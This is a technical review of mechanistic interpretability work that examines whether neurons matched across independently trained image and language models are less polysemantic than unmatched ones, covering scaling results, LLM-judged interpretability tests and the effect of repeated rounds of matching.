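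The model also predicts that matched neurons become cleaner on average as networks grow. In the example, the average isolation score of the matchable neurons rises from about 140 to about 1,400. But this increase comes entirely from the few most important features. The formula depends only on the ratio of a feature's rank to the cutoff, so the median matchable neuron scores about 7 in both networks. In both, about 29 percent of the matchable neurons score below 3, which means more than a quarter of their variance comes from something other than their main feature. So the model does not predict that a larger proportion of the matched neurons will be clean in a larger network.

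The slow growth in the number of matches depends on letting a single neuron's isolation increase without limit. The assumption about variance allows this because it limits the average neuron but not any particular one. With 10,000 neurons and $\beta = 2$, the most important feature takes about 60 percent of the budget if the scores are added rank by rank rather than approximated by a smooth curve. If no score could exceed 100, the top features' excess budget would go to features further down the ranking, and the cutoff would grow in proportion to $N$. About 3.9 percent of neurons would then be matchable with either 10,000 neurons or a million. Slow growth is thus weaker support for the explanation than it first appears, because with a cap on isolation the same argument predicts proportional growth.

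### From isolation to an actual match

The model refers to isolation scores, but a researcher who matches real neurons sees only correlations. Dravid and colleagues connect the two with the formula

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}},$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores of the same feature in the two networks. This is $\sqrt{qq'}$ in another form, and it reduces to $s/(1+s)$ when the scores are equal.

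The formula is correct if the private mixtures are uncorrelated, but random mixtures overlap a little by chance. If each mixture draws on $L$ features in random proportions, the overlap typically changes the correlation by up to about $1/((1+s)\sqrt{L})$. When the score $s$ is 1, that is 0.005 with 10,000 features and 0.16 with ten. The approximation is therefore accurate only if many features could plausibly share the neuron. The common feature must also push both neurons in the same direction. Otherwise the correlation is negative, and the search for the highest correlation misses the pair.

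A larger gap between the formula and the matching rule is that the rule sets no minimum correlation. Dravid and colleagues interpret mutual nearest neighbour matching as a filter for well-isolated features, but poorly isolated ones can also pass. In the same network of 10,000 neurons, if the private mixtures draw on 10,000 features, a neuron's best correlation with an unrelated neuron would typically be about 0.04. A neuron with an isolation score of 0.1 correlates at 0.09 with its counterpart, so the two would usually be mutual nearest neighbours even though 91 percent of each one's variance comes from other features. Lowering the required score from 1 to 0.1 adds about 25 neurons to the model's 71 matchable ones. The predicted rate of growth stays the same, but about a quarter of the matched neurons would get most of their variance from features other than the one they share with their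 counterparts.

Dravid and colleagues tested the derivation on synthetic networks with between 1,024 and 131,072 neurons. They gave each neuron a main feature with the isolation score that the model predicts and added a random background. The number of mutual nearest neighbour matches grew at close to the predicted rate for values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. This confirms that the matching procedure reproduces the predicted growth when the assumptions hold. It can't show whether they hold in real networks, because the researchers gave both synthetic networks the same features with the same scores and drew the backgrounds independently.

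### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that independently trained networks rank features by importance in roughly the same way, and that the other features on each neuron differ from network to network. A shared ranking is plausible for networks that differ only in their seed, since the data and training objective are identical. It is less certain for networks trained on different data or for different tasks, where a feature that is important in one may matter little in the other.

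Dravid and colleagues also assume that a network benefits from isolating a feature in a single neuron. But later layers can read a combination of neurons just as well, so a feature could be important and easy to read without having its own neuron. A feature's importance would then predict how accurately the network represents it, but not whether the filter can find it.

The assumption that mixtures differ between networks is the most doubtful, because real features are not independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network compressing records of which words occur together in internet text arranged features according to which ones were active at the same time. These patterns of co-occurrence come from the data, so they should push separately trained networks towards similar arrangements.

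*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures this similarity in toy classifiers. The researchers calculated the angle between the directions that represent each pair of classes, then compared the full set of angles across ten networks with different seeds. The angles correlated between networks at only 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but at 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the angles between them, so two networks can have the same angles and still spread the features over their neurons differently.

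## Matches between networks that differ only in their random seed

Neurons are most likely to match across networks that differ only in their seed, because features are most likely to have the same order of importance in these networks. Researchers have matched neurons in such networks since at least 2015, first in image classifiers and later in language models. They usually counted the matches and examined some of the matched neurons, but rarely measured whether the unmatched neurons were more polysemantic.

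### Image classifiers

Li and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled photographs to train four networks based on the image classifier AlexNet. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. The researchers then went layer by layer, looking for neurons in one network that matched neurons in another.

Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart. In the first layer, the best correlations were close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. For the well-matched neurons, semi-matching and one-to-one assignment mostly chose the same partner, so the second network usually had a separate counterpart for each. In deeper layers, far fewer neurons had a match:

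| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A filter with a minimum correlation of 0.5 would therefore keep about 480 of the 1,376 neurons, but only about 30 of the 384 in the fourth layer. Some of the 480 could well be polysemantic, because a neuron that mixes two features equally can correlate at 0.71 with a neuron for one of them.

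Li and colleagues did not attribute the unmatched neurons to polysemanticity. They thought some neurons detect rare features that only some networks learn. They also considered that the second network might use several neurons to represent what a single neuron represents in the first. They tested this by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. With the heaviest penalty, which leaves almost nothing to predict from, the error was about 0.5 in every layer.

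In the first layer, a lighter penalty reduced the error to about 0.24, using an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each neuron. Small groups of neurons in the two networks therefore seem to represent much the same information but divide it up differently. In the second layer, using an average of 2.5 neurons reduced the error only to 0.39. In the three deeper layers, the error never fell below 0.38, even with no penalty. Li and colleagues could not fully explain this. The method may be partly responsible, since adding a small penalty reduced the error in these layers, which should not happen if the weights found without a penalty already fit as well as they can.

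Superposition could also explain the poor predictions, because weighted sums of the neurons could not then fully separate all the features. A neuron that mixes two features would be hard to predict from another network's neurons, even if that network represents both.

Longon and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. When they replaced the neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, the two networks matched better in the deep layers, as they had in most of the toy models. One network's neurons were also easier to predict from the other's autoencoder units than from the other's neurons. This suggests that many unmatched neurons in deep layers are mixtures of features that both networks have. But these results are for whole layers, so they don't show which neurons are mixtures.

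Two other studies disagree about how similar such networks are. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared groups of neurons instead of single ones, looking for a group in each network that could reproduce the other. It reports only a few such matches, all small. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested whether networks share the same neuron axes by gradually rotating the axes of one network in pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers with different seeds. The networks aligned best on their original axes, which would not happen if each network's axes were arbitrary. The two results are compatible if a minority of neurons match well and most of the rest don't, as Li and colleagues found in the deeper layers.

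Li and colleagues came close to asking whether matching can identify polysemantic neurons. They mention neurons that fire for both wheels and faces, and suggest that future work use matching to test whether networks learn such neurons consistently because they are useful, or whether they are just imperfect features on which training got stuck.

### GPT-2 models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* is the most detailed study of matching across seeds in language models. The researchers used five small and five medium GPT-2 models, and repeated the main experiment on Pythia-160M. They compared each neuron in one reference model with every neuron in the other four, on 100 million tokens of varied text. Two medium models produce roughly 80 terabytes of activations on that much text, so the researchers kept only running totals and calculated the correlations from those.

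They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. Few neurons were:

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The paper gives the share for GPT-2 medium as 1.23 percent, which doesn't quite agree with its own count.)

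These shares are much lower than the share of AlexNet neurons that had a match above 0.5, which was about 35 percent. One reason is that the GPT-2 researchers subtracted a baseline before applying the threshold, while Li and colleagues used the raw correlation. The networks and data also differ, so the figures don't show that language models have fewer clean neurons than image classifiers.

The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would explain why GPT-2 small's share is over three times GPT-2 medium's. But Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, and its share is as low as GPT-2 medium's. Something other than size must explain at least the difference between the two small models. They were trained on different text, for example, and only GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of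 the network during training.

The search covered every layer, but a neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other model. This makes it less likely that the matches are accidents, since accidental matches would have no obvious reason to line up by depth.

### Matches during training

To study when universal neurons appear, Nandan and colleagues compared five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which is 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74 percent at the first checkpoint, 5.56 percent at the second and 5.71 percent at the third. The first checkpoint already had 83 percent as many universal neurons as the third, so most of the growth happened in the first quarter of training. Without an earlier checkpoint, the study can't show when in that quarter it happened.

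All three shares are higher than the 4.16 percent in the earlier study of GPT-2 small, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately. A neuron can then pass with one unusually good match, even if its average over four models would fall below the threshold. Their much smaller sample of text may also have affected the shares.

More than 80 percent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90 percent in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle. But if exactly 80 percent persisted, about a third of the universal neurons at the second checkpoint would be new. Some of this turnover may mean little, because a neuron counts as lost if its excess correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49, even though it has hardly changed.

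As a group, universal neurons affect the model's predictions much more than the others do, and Nandan and colleagues found by far the largest effect in the first layer. The others' small effect is surprising because there are nearly 35,000 of them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, by contrast, warns that focusing on a few neurons ignores the vast majority of what the network computes. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that a network can do without its unmatched neurons. Nandan and colleagues also did not examine what the neurons respond to, so their results don't show whether the neurons that become universal also become less polysemantic.

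### What the matched neurons respond to

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* offers two kinds of evidence that universal neurons tend to be monosemantic, the first of which is statistical. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. Universal neurons usually have a large negative bias, so this sum is negative most of the time and the neuron is mostly off. Occasionally the sum is very positive, which gives its distribution high skew and kurtosis. For other neurons, the sum typically has a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a bell curve.

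We would expect these patterns if each universal neuron responded to a single feature while the others responded a little to many things, since the sum of many small independent influences forms a bell curve. But the statistics show only that universal neurons fire rarely, not that each has one meaning.

Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers define universal neurons. Subtracting the random-mixing baseline penalises neurons that follow broad properties of the text, so it may favour neurons that fire rarely.

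Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron that has them is presumably useful enough to outweigh the penalty. This supports the argument from importance, but it doesn't show that each of these neurons has only one feature.

The second kind of evidence comes from inspecting the neurons. The researchers examined many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests and sorted the neurons into families.

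Unigram neurons, the most common family, fire on a particular word or part of a word and are concentrated in the first two layers. Some are alphabet neurons, which fire most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons respond to how far into the passage a token comes, whatever the token is, and occur mainly in the first three layers.

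Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network. Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context, such as medical text, non-English text, or places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

Most of these neurons would count as monosemantic under a loose definition of a feature. Many of the features are simple and very common, which fits the idea that networks dedicate neurons to the most important features. A filter that selected such neurons would show clearly how a model handles words, grammar and position, but it might reveal less about rarer or more abstract features.

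Almost all universal neurons in the later layers have a recognisable effect on the model's prediction of the next token. Some raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. Others divide the whole vocabulary in two, for example by favouring tokens that begin with a space over those that don't. However, a neuron with a coherent effect on the output may still activate on unrelated inputs.

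### Comparing matched and unmatched neurons

The automated tests could have provided a direct comparison. Each test uses a yes-or-no label for every token, such as whether it contains a digit, and calculates how much of the variance in a neuron's activations the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

where $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens for which the label is true. If a neuron is on exactly when the label is true and off otherwise, the score is 1. If it is also on for a second, unrelated feature that is equally rare, the label explains only about half the variance and the score is about 0.5. If the second feature is a tenth as common as the first, the score is about 0.91. A high score therefore leaves little room for another common meaning, although a low score could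 just mean that nobody has written the right test.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* does not report interpretability scores for a comparable set of unmatched neurons. The researchers inspected only universal neurons by hand, and they knew the neurons were universal. They compared the two groups on statistics such as kurtosis, but did not rate the interpretability of both groups blind on a common scale. The paper concludes that universal neurons are "often interpretable" without giving a percentage.

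Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much the filter helps. If 90 percent of universal neurons had one clear meaning, the filter would be very effective if only 10 percent of the other neurons did, but would only discard most of the network if 90 percent of them did too. The polysemantic neurons that other researchers have found make the second case unlikely, but they don't establish how large the difference is. A better test would mix equal numbers of matched and unmatched neurons from the same layers and have people or a model judge them without knowing which were which.

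*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It begins with a theorem about an idealised network with exactly as many neurons as features to represent. If features and activations are never negative, and the network keeps its activations as small as possible, then under some further assumptions the best solution gives each neuron exactly one feature. Two networks that reached this solution from different seeds would match neuron for neuron.

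In simulations with ten seeds, networks with nonnegative activations slowly approached the one-feature-per-neuron solution when the features were sparse. When Zhou and Klindt allowed negative activations or used features with a different distribution, the neurons remained mixtures, although each layer as a whole still represented all the features. The theorem doesn't cover superposition.

Zhou and Klindt then tested whether cleaner neurons match better in real networks. They gave every neuron in four image networks an automated interpretability score, then found its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in each of the other three networks. In all twelve comparisons, neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have better matches. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same four networks, but their consistency is good evidence that matching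 favours interpretable neurons.

These comparisons used networks with different architectures, so they don't test networks that differ only in their seed. The relationship probably also holds for those networks, but it could be weaker if networks with the same architecture share more of their mixtures, or stronger if they dedicate neurons to the same features more reliably.

The relationship was weaker in the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. Zhou and Klindt tested these on the 100,000 most common individual words in Wikipedia, which is a poor test for neurons that depend on context, such as those that respond to the previous token or the topic of a passage. All the neurons scored close to the maximum on the ordinary version of the interpretability score, so Zhou and Klindt used a more finely graded version to distinguish them.

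Even if cleaner neurons tend to match better, many of the matched neurons can still be polysemantic. If interpretability and match quality were both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, about a quarter of the best-matched 5 percent of neurons would still be less interpretable than the network's median neuron, compared with half of all neurons.

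## Matches across architectures, tasks and model sizes

Networks that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, training objective and data, any of which could make two neurons alike. If the architecture and objective also differ, a match is better evidence that both neurons respond to something in the data. Dravid and colleagues looked for such matches between image models in 2023. In their 2026 study, they compared matched and unmatched neurons in much larger image and language models, which is probably the most direct test of the filter so far.

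### Image recognition and image generation

The 2023 study covered eight image models. Of the five that recognise images, one learned from class labels, one from captions, and three from images alone. The other three models generate images.

Each search started from one generator, which produced 1,600 images. For their full lists of shared concepts, the researchers kept only the generator neurons that had a match in all five recognition models. After they grouped duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained. Several neurons can belong to one concept, but 50 concepts is still few for networks of this size. One recognition model, a standard vision transformer, has about 37,000 neurons.

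Many of the concepts are easy to name. For images of tench, a fish usually photographed in the hands of the person who caught it, they include the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. Others are visual properties, such as contours, shading and skin tone. The method did not require a list of concepts in advance, so it could find properties a human annotator might not have thought to label.

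The generator also helps to identify what a neuron responds to. Dravid and colleagues started from several random points and searched for generated images that reproduced a matched pair's pattern of activation. One pair was active on a red hat, and the images showed that the shared concept was the colour red, not hats. Some starting points might also lead to images of a second concept, if the neurons respond to one. But the researchers used the search to illustrate individual neurons, and did not count how many matched neurons responded to more than one concept.

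They also edited images by changing the target activations of one or two matched neurons and searching for an image that produced them. Lowering the activations removed the beer from a glass and the food from a plate, and reduced the water in a fountain. The edits are good evidence that these neurons represent beer, water and food, but weaker evidence that they represent nothing else, because a neuron could also represent something that was not in the original image and so could not be removed.

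A more basic problem is that the images were often very similar to each other. One of the generators was trained only on pictures of cats, so it could produce only cats. Suppose a neuron in a recognition model responds to both cats' ears and church spires. On images of cats, it behaves exactly like a neuron that responds only to ears, and can match one perfectly. A filter that used these images would keep the neuron, and anyone who inspected it on the same images would also conclude that it was monosemantic.

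Matches can also reflect context. One matched concept seems to be a dog's tongue. In one picture, though, the neurons in two of the models were active where the tongue would normally be, even though the dog's mouth hid it. The two models may have learned the same association between tongues and their surroundings. Dravid and colleagues cite this as an example of the spurious correlations their method can pick up.

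The method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. The researchers suspected that the noisy image entering each step determined the result more than any particular neuron did. The 2026 study found many matches in diffusion models that need only one step. This fits the explanation, although the newer models also have a different architecture.

### The number of matches in larger models

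In the 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from different families. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The image models had up to 5 billion parameters and 600,000 neurons, and each pair consisted of a diffusion model and a recognition model. The researchers call a neuron a Rosetta neuron if it and a neuron in the other model are mutual nearest neighbours.

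In both language and image models, the number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the number of neurons. The researchers fitted a power law,

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the number of Rosetta neurons, $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. With an exponent in this range, a model with ten times as many neurons has about three to five times as many matches. Over the full range of language models, from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches would grow by a factor of 7 to 15, while their share of all neurons would fall to between 14 and 31 percent of its starting value.

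The fits have an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but each uses only three to six pairs of models. Three evenly spaced points can give an $R^2$ of 0.99 even if the exponent is 0.5 between the first two and 0.7 between the last two. The data therefore support slower-than-proportional growth much better than a constant exponent. The exponents also stayed in a narrow range below 1 when each neuron could have several nearest neighbours, so this slower growth doesn't depend on how strict the mutual rule is.

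This agrees in part with the guess in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that universal neurons are a smaller share of larger models. The guess was based mainly on two sizes of GPT-2, and the new study covers a much wider range. But the two studies differ on whether the number of matched neurons grows with model size. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so with exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, the number of universal neurons should have grown from about 1,530 to between 2,500 and 3,000, but it fell to 1,253.

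The difference may come from the matching rules. A universal neuron must have an excess correlation above 0.5, while a Rosetta neuron has no minimum correlation. Some of the extra Rosetta neurons in larger models could be weak matches that the stricter rule would reject. Counting Rosetta neurons above several correlation thresholds would show whether the number of strong matches also grows. Alternatively, GPT-2 medium could be an exception, since two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

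### Comparing what the neurons do

The filter discards a larger share of neurons in larger models because a smaller share match, but it could still be useful if the neurons it keeps are less polysemantic. The capacity model in the same study predicts that matched neurons become more isolated on average as model size increases, while the rest become more mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect and tested it separately in language and image models.

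For language models, the measure was the kurtosis of a neuron's output weights, which is high if the neuron affects a small set of tokens much more than the rest of the vocabulary. The average excess kurtosis of Pythia neurons that had a match in OPT increased with model size, while the average for Pythia's unmatched neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

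Depth seems unlikely to explain all of this difference. Neurons in later layers tend to act more directly on the vocabulary, so if matched neurons were concentrated there, their average kurtosis would be higher even if matching had nothing to do with selectivity. But the matched neurons in Pythia are spread over many layers, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model they are more concentrated in the early ones. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also ranked each universal neuron against others in the same layer, and found that universal neurons tend to have high output kurtosis in GPT-2 and the smallest Pythia model it tested.

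The bigger problem is that output kurtosis does not measure what activates a neuron. A neuron that fires on both French text and Go code could raise the probability of the same single token in both cases. It would then have high kurtosis despite being polysemantic.

A few extreme neurons can also raise an average. If one matched neuron in a hundred had an excess kurtosis of 500 and the others had zero, the average would be 5. We would expect something like this from the capacity model, since the increase in average isolation it predicts comes entirely from the most important features. The median kurtosis would better show whether a typical matched neuron becomes more selective.

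The test on image models comes closer to measuring polysemanticity. At each model size, Dravid and colleagues took five separate sets of 100 matched neurons from the recognition model OpenCLIP and five sets of 100 unmatched ones. GPT-5.4 judged each neuron from its top 20 images, and the prompt did not indicate whether the neuron had a match.

GPT-5.4 classified a higher share of matched neurons than unmatched neurons as monosemantic. This share increased with model size for matched neurons and decreased for unmatched ones. The researchers found the same trends in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models. With 500 neurons in each group, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points.

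The share of matched neurons that GPT-5.4 judges monosemantic increases with size more than the capacity model predicts. In the capacity model, the proportion of well-isolated neurons among the matched ones hardly changes with size, so this share should stay about the same if GPT-5.4 applies a roughly fixed standard. The increase suggests that a typical matched neuron becomes cleaner, or at least that its top images become easier to summarise.

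Clearer images probably don't explain why matched neurons were easier to summarise in larger models. The images for each model size came from the diffusion model in that pair, and larger diffusion models may produce clearer ones. But clearer images should also help GPT-5.4 with the unmatched neurons, and the share of those it could summarise fell. An effect of layer depth is harder to rule out. The researchers drew the unmatched neurons at random from each model and do not report balancing the two groups by layer, so the comparison may partly be between layers.

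#### How far to trust the judge

Dravid and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 with a prediction task on 100 random neurons at a time. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it had to pick out the next five from a set that also contained five from the bottom half of the ranking. It classified 79 percent of the images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its predictions that an image would activate the neuron were right 87 percent of the time, but it found only 70 percent of the images that did.

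The task shows that GPT-5.4 can learn something real about a neuron from 20 images, but not that its verdicts on polysemanticity are right. If a neuron responded to dogs and violins, a judge that noticed both could choose every dog and violin in the test and score perfectly. It could still wrongly call the neuron monosemantic, for example by deciding that both are "brown, curved objects".

The prompt makes this kind of mistake more likely because it asks GPT-5.4 to consider textures, shapes and abstract concepts, including ones that are hard to name. This is reasonable, since some clean neurons do respond to such things, but with enough freedom a judge can find something in common between almost any 20 pictures. A lenient judge would overestimate how many neurons are monosemantic in both groups, but it would bias the comparison only if it were more lenient towards one group.

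The top 20 images also cover very little of a neuron's behaviour. They are 0.04 percent of the 50,000 images that the researchers generated, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. A neuron that responds very strongly to one breed of dog and slightly less strongly to violins could therefore have 20 dogs of that breed as its top 20, and no judge could detect the violins from those images.

As the number of images increased from 2 to 50, GPT-5.4 called fewer neurons monosemantic, as expected, although the shares began to level off at around 20 images. The difference between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same throughout, which makes it more credible that the groups really differ. But even 50 images could all come from one class, so sampling images at every level of activation would be a fairer test of the whole neuron.

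All of the images also came from ImageNet classes, which are mostly animals and everyday objects. OpenCLIP learned from a much wider range of captioned pictures. As with the pictures of cats, the matching and the judge could both miss a neuron's second meaning, such as company logos, if it fell outside the range of the images.

Even if matched neurons were reliably more likely to be monosemantic than unmatched ones, a match would not prove that a particular neuron is monosemantic. If 70 percent of matched neurons and 30 percent of unmatched ones were monosemantic, the filter would be useful for choosing neurons to study, but 30 percent of the neurons it kept would still be polysemantic.

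### Specialised neurons in larger language models

The universal neurons in GPT-2 respond mainly to common features, but matches between larger models seem to be more varied.

Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 text excerpts that most activated each matched neuron in Pythia and recorded what kind of document each excerpt came from. They scored each category by dividing its share of the excerpts by its share of all tokens. Code makes up about 12 percent of the tokens, so it would score 2 if 24 percent of the excerpts were code.

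In larger models, more of the matched neurons' top excerpts came from code and mathematics, and fewer came from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of the same text mixture, so the larger ones had not been trained on more code. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no similar shift. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar.

These results fit the idea that larger networks can dedicate neurons to less important features, and that these neurons can then be matched. They are weaker evidence about polysemanticity. A neuron that fires on closing brackets in Python and on the word "server" in configuration files would count as fully specialised in code, despite having two meanings. A neuron that detects commas would look unspecialised, even if it never fired on anything else, because commas occur everywhere.

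The mathematics category is also narrow, containing only DeepMind's automatically generated exercises, while arXiv papers count as scientific text. A neuron that looks specialised in mathematics may have learned to recognise the format of these exercises, such as the wording of the questions, rather than anything mathematical.

### Selecting JavaScript with one neuron

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons were selective enough to be useful. From the Pythia neurons that a language model had labelled as JavaScript-related, they chose one with a match in OPT and one without, in each case taking the neuron with the strongest average activation on its top excerpts. They chose both before testing either on the new data, so they could not have picked the pair with the most striking result.

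They used each neuron to select 16 million tokens from the collection of code in six languages. This matches the size of the collection's JavaScript portion, about 6 percent of the whole. To test whether the selection was useful, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on it and measured the model's perplexity on other JavaScript functions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

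| Training data | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All functions labelled JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron was almost as good as the true labels, with a perplexity difference of 0.01, well within the margin of error. This single neuron separated JavaScript well from five other languages, even though it was chosen without any examples from this collection.

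The result for the unmatched neuron is harder to interpret. Each method selected the same amount of code, so an F1 of 0.09 means that only about 9 percent of the code this neuron selected was JavaScript. Yet compared with random functions, its selection lowered perplexity by 0.36, which is 62 percent of the possible 0.58. So little additional JavaScript seems unlikely to explain this improvement. More likely, the neuron selected code that resembles JavaScript, such as PHP, from which the model could learn much of the same syntax.

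If so, the experiment shows matching favouring a narrow feature over a broad one, which is different from favouring one meaning over several.

The matched neuron's F1 of 0.98 has a similar limitation. The collection contains only code, so the score shows that the neuron rarely activates more strongly on Python or PHP than on JavaScript. The score would be the same if the neuron also fired on text other than code. The neuron's top excerpts came from a much broader collection of text and did not suggest a second meaning of this kind, but they show only what activates the neuron most strongly.

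With only one neuron of each kind, researchers also can't tell how typical either one is. If a third of the unmatched neurons labelled as JavaScript-related were excellent detectors, picking one at random would still give a poor detector two times out of three. To estimate the difference between the groups, researchers would need to test many neurons of each kind, preferably for several languages. This would take little compute, because calculating F1 requires only the activations and the labels.

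### A model family that breaks the pattern

The relationship between model size and the number of matches varies between model families. Dravid and colleagues repeated the count of matches with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and found no clear relationship with size.

They suspect the cause is the additional constraints used in training DINOv3. These push its intermediate activations to keep statistical properties they had earlier in training, which may alter how features are arranged across neurons. The researchers have not tested this explanation by training the same model with and without the constraints.

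A neuron can therefore fail the filter because of how the comparison model was trained, regardless of what the neuron responds to. If a researcher used DINOv3 to filter another model's neurons, the number that survived might depend more on DINOv3 than on how many of those neurons were polysemantic. The count also doesn't show whether the neurons that match in DINOv3 are as monosemantic as those in DINOv2. Showing GPT-5.4 the images that most activate each group would be a simple way to find out.

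## What repeated rounds add

Some polysemantic neurons survive one round of matching, so the obvious next step is to match the survivors again. No published study appears to have measured polysemanticity after each round, so the arguments and calculations below are original, except for findings credited to named studies. Nobody has tested them on trained networks.

### Repeating the test on the same two networks

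If nothing changes between rounds except the removal of unmatched neurons, the second round removes nothing. Suppose neuron $u$ in network A and neuron $v$ in network B are mutual nearest neighbours in the first round. Then no neuron in B correlates more strongly with $u$ than $v$ does, and no neuron in A correlates more strongly with $v$ than $u$ does. Removing other neurons can't change this, so $u$ and $v$ are still mutual nearest neighbours in the second round, as is every other surviving pair.

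A minimum correlation leads to the same result, because correlation is symmetric. If $u$ passes because of $v$, then $v$ also passes because of $u$, so neither loses its partner. One-to-one assignment with a threshold is also stable, because the first round would have used any better pairing of the survivors.

Excess correlation is an exception, because two matched neurons can have different baselines. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are each other's best match, with a correlation of 0.70, and the baseline is 0.15 for $u$ and 0.25 for $v$. Then $u$ has an excess of 0.55 and passes a threshold of 0.5, while $v$ has an excess of 0.45 and fails. Once $v$ is removed, $u$ has no partner and fails in the second round. But this has little to do with how many meanings either neuron has.

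Recalculating the baseline after each round would also distort the result. In the earlier idealised layer of 4,096 neurons, a neuron's best correlation with a random mixture would be about 0.06 times its correlation with its real partner. GPT-2 medium has an average of 52 universal neurons per layer. If only those remained, with an equal number of random mixtures, that ratio would rise to about 0.3. A neuron would then need a correlation of about 0.72 with its real partner, instead of 0.53, to have an excess of 0.5, so the second round would remove more neurons just because the test had become stricter.

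A second round on the same networks can find something new if it uses different inputs. The neuron that responds to cats' ears and church spires could match an ear neuron perfectly on pictures of cats, but not on pictures of buildings. A single round with a wider range of inputs provides most of this benefit, but separate tests are stricter than one pooled test when a second meaning is rare. Suppose two neurons share a feature, and each also has a private feature. If the shared feature is 100 times as common as each private one in ordinary text, the neurons correlate at 0.99 on that text, but at only 0.5 on text in which all three features are equally common.

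### Three networks that test each other

With three networks, a second round can remove neurons that passed the first. Suppose a neuron passes only if it correlates at 0.6 or more with some neuron in each of the other two networks. Network A has a neuron that responds equally to two unrelated features, $f$ and $g$. Network B has a neuron for $f$ alone, and network C has a neuron for $g$ alone. The mixed neuron correlates at 0.71 with each of the other two, which do not correlate with each other. If these neurons have no other matches, the first round keeps the mixed neuron and removes the other two. The second round then removes the mixed neuron because its matches are gone.

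In the first round, the mixed neuron passes because it has a match in both B and C. The $f$ neuron in B fails because it has no match in C, and the $g$ neuron in C fails because it has no match in B. In the second round, the mixed neuron fails because both of its matches are gone.

Repetition has removed the polysemantic neuron, but only after removing two monosemantic ones. If C also has a neuron for $f$, repetition never removes the polysemantic neuron. The $f$ neurons in B and C and the polysemantic neuron in A all match each other, so all three survive every round.

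Mixed neurons can survive even if no two networks mix the same features. Suppose that each network represents three features with two neurons, and that each combines a different pair:

| Network | Mixed neuron | Single-feature neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | $f + g$ | $h$ |
| B | $f + h$ | $g$ |
| C | $g + h$ | $f$ |

The mixed neuron in A correlates at 0.71 with the $g$ neuron in B and the $f$ neuron in C. The $h$ neuron in A correlates at 0.71 with the mixed neurons in both B and C. The same pattern holds for the other four neurons, so all six pass every round, and three of them are polysemantic. Requiring mutual nearest neighbours doesn't filter these three out, because all of the matches are mutual.

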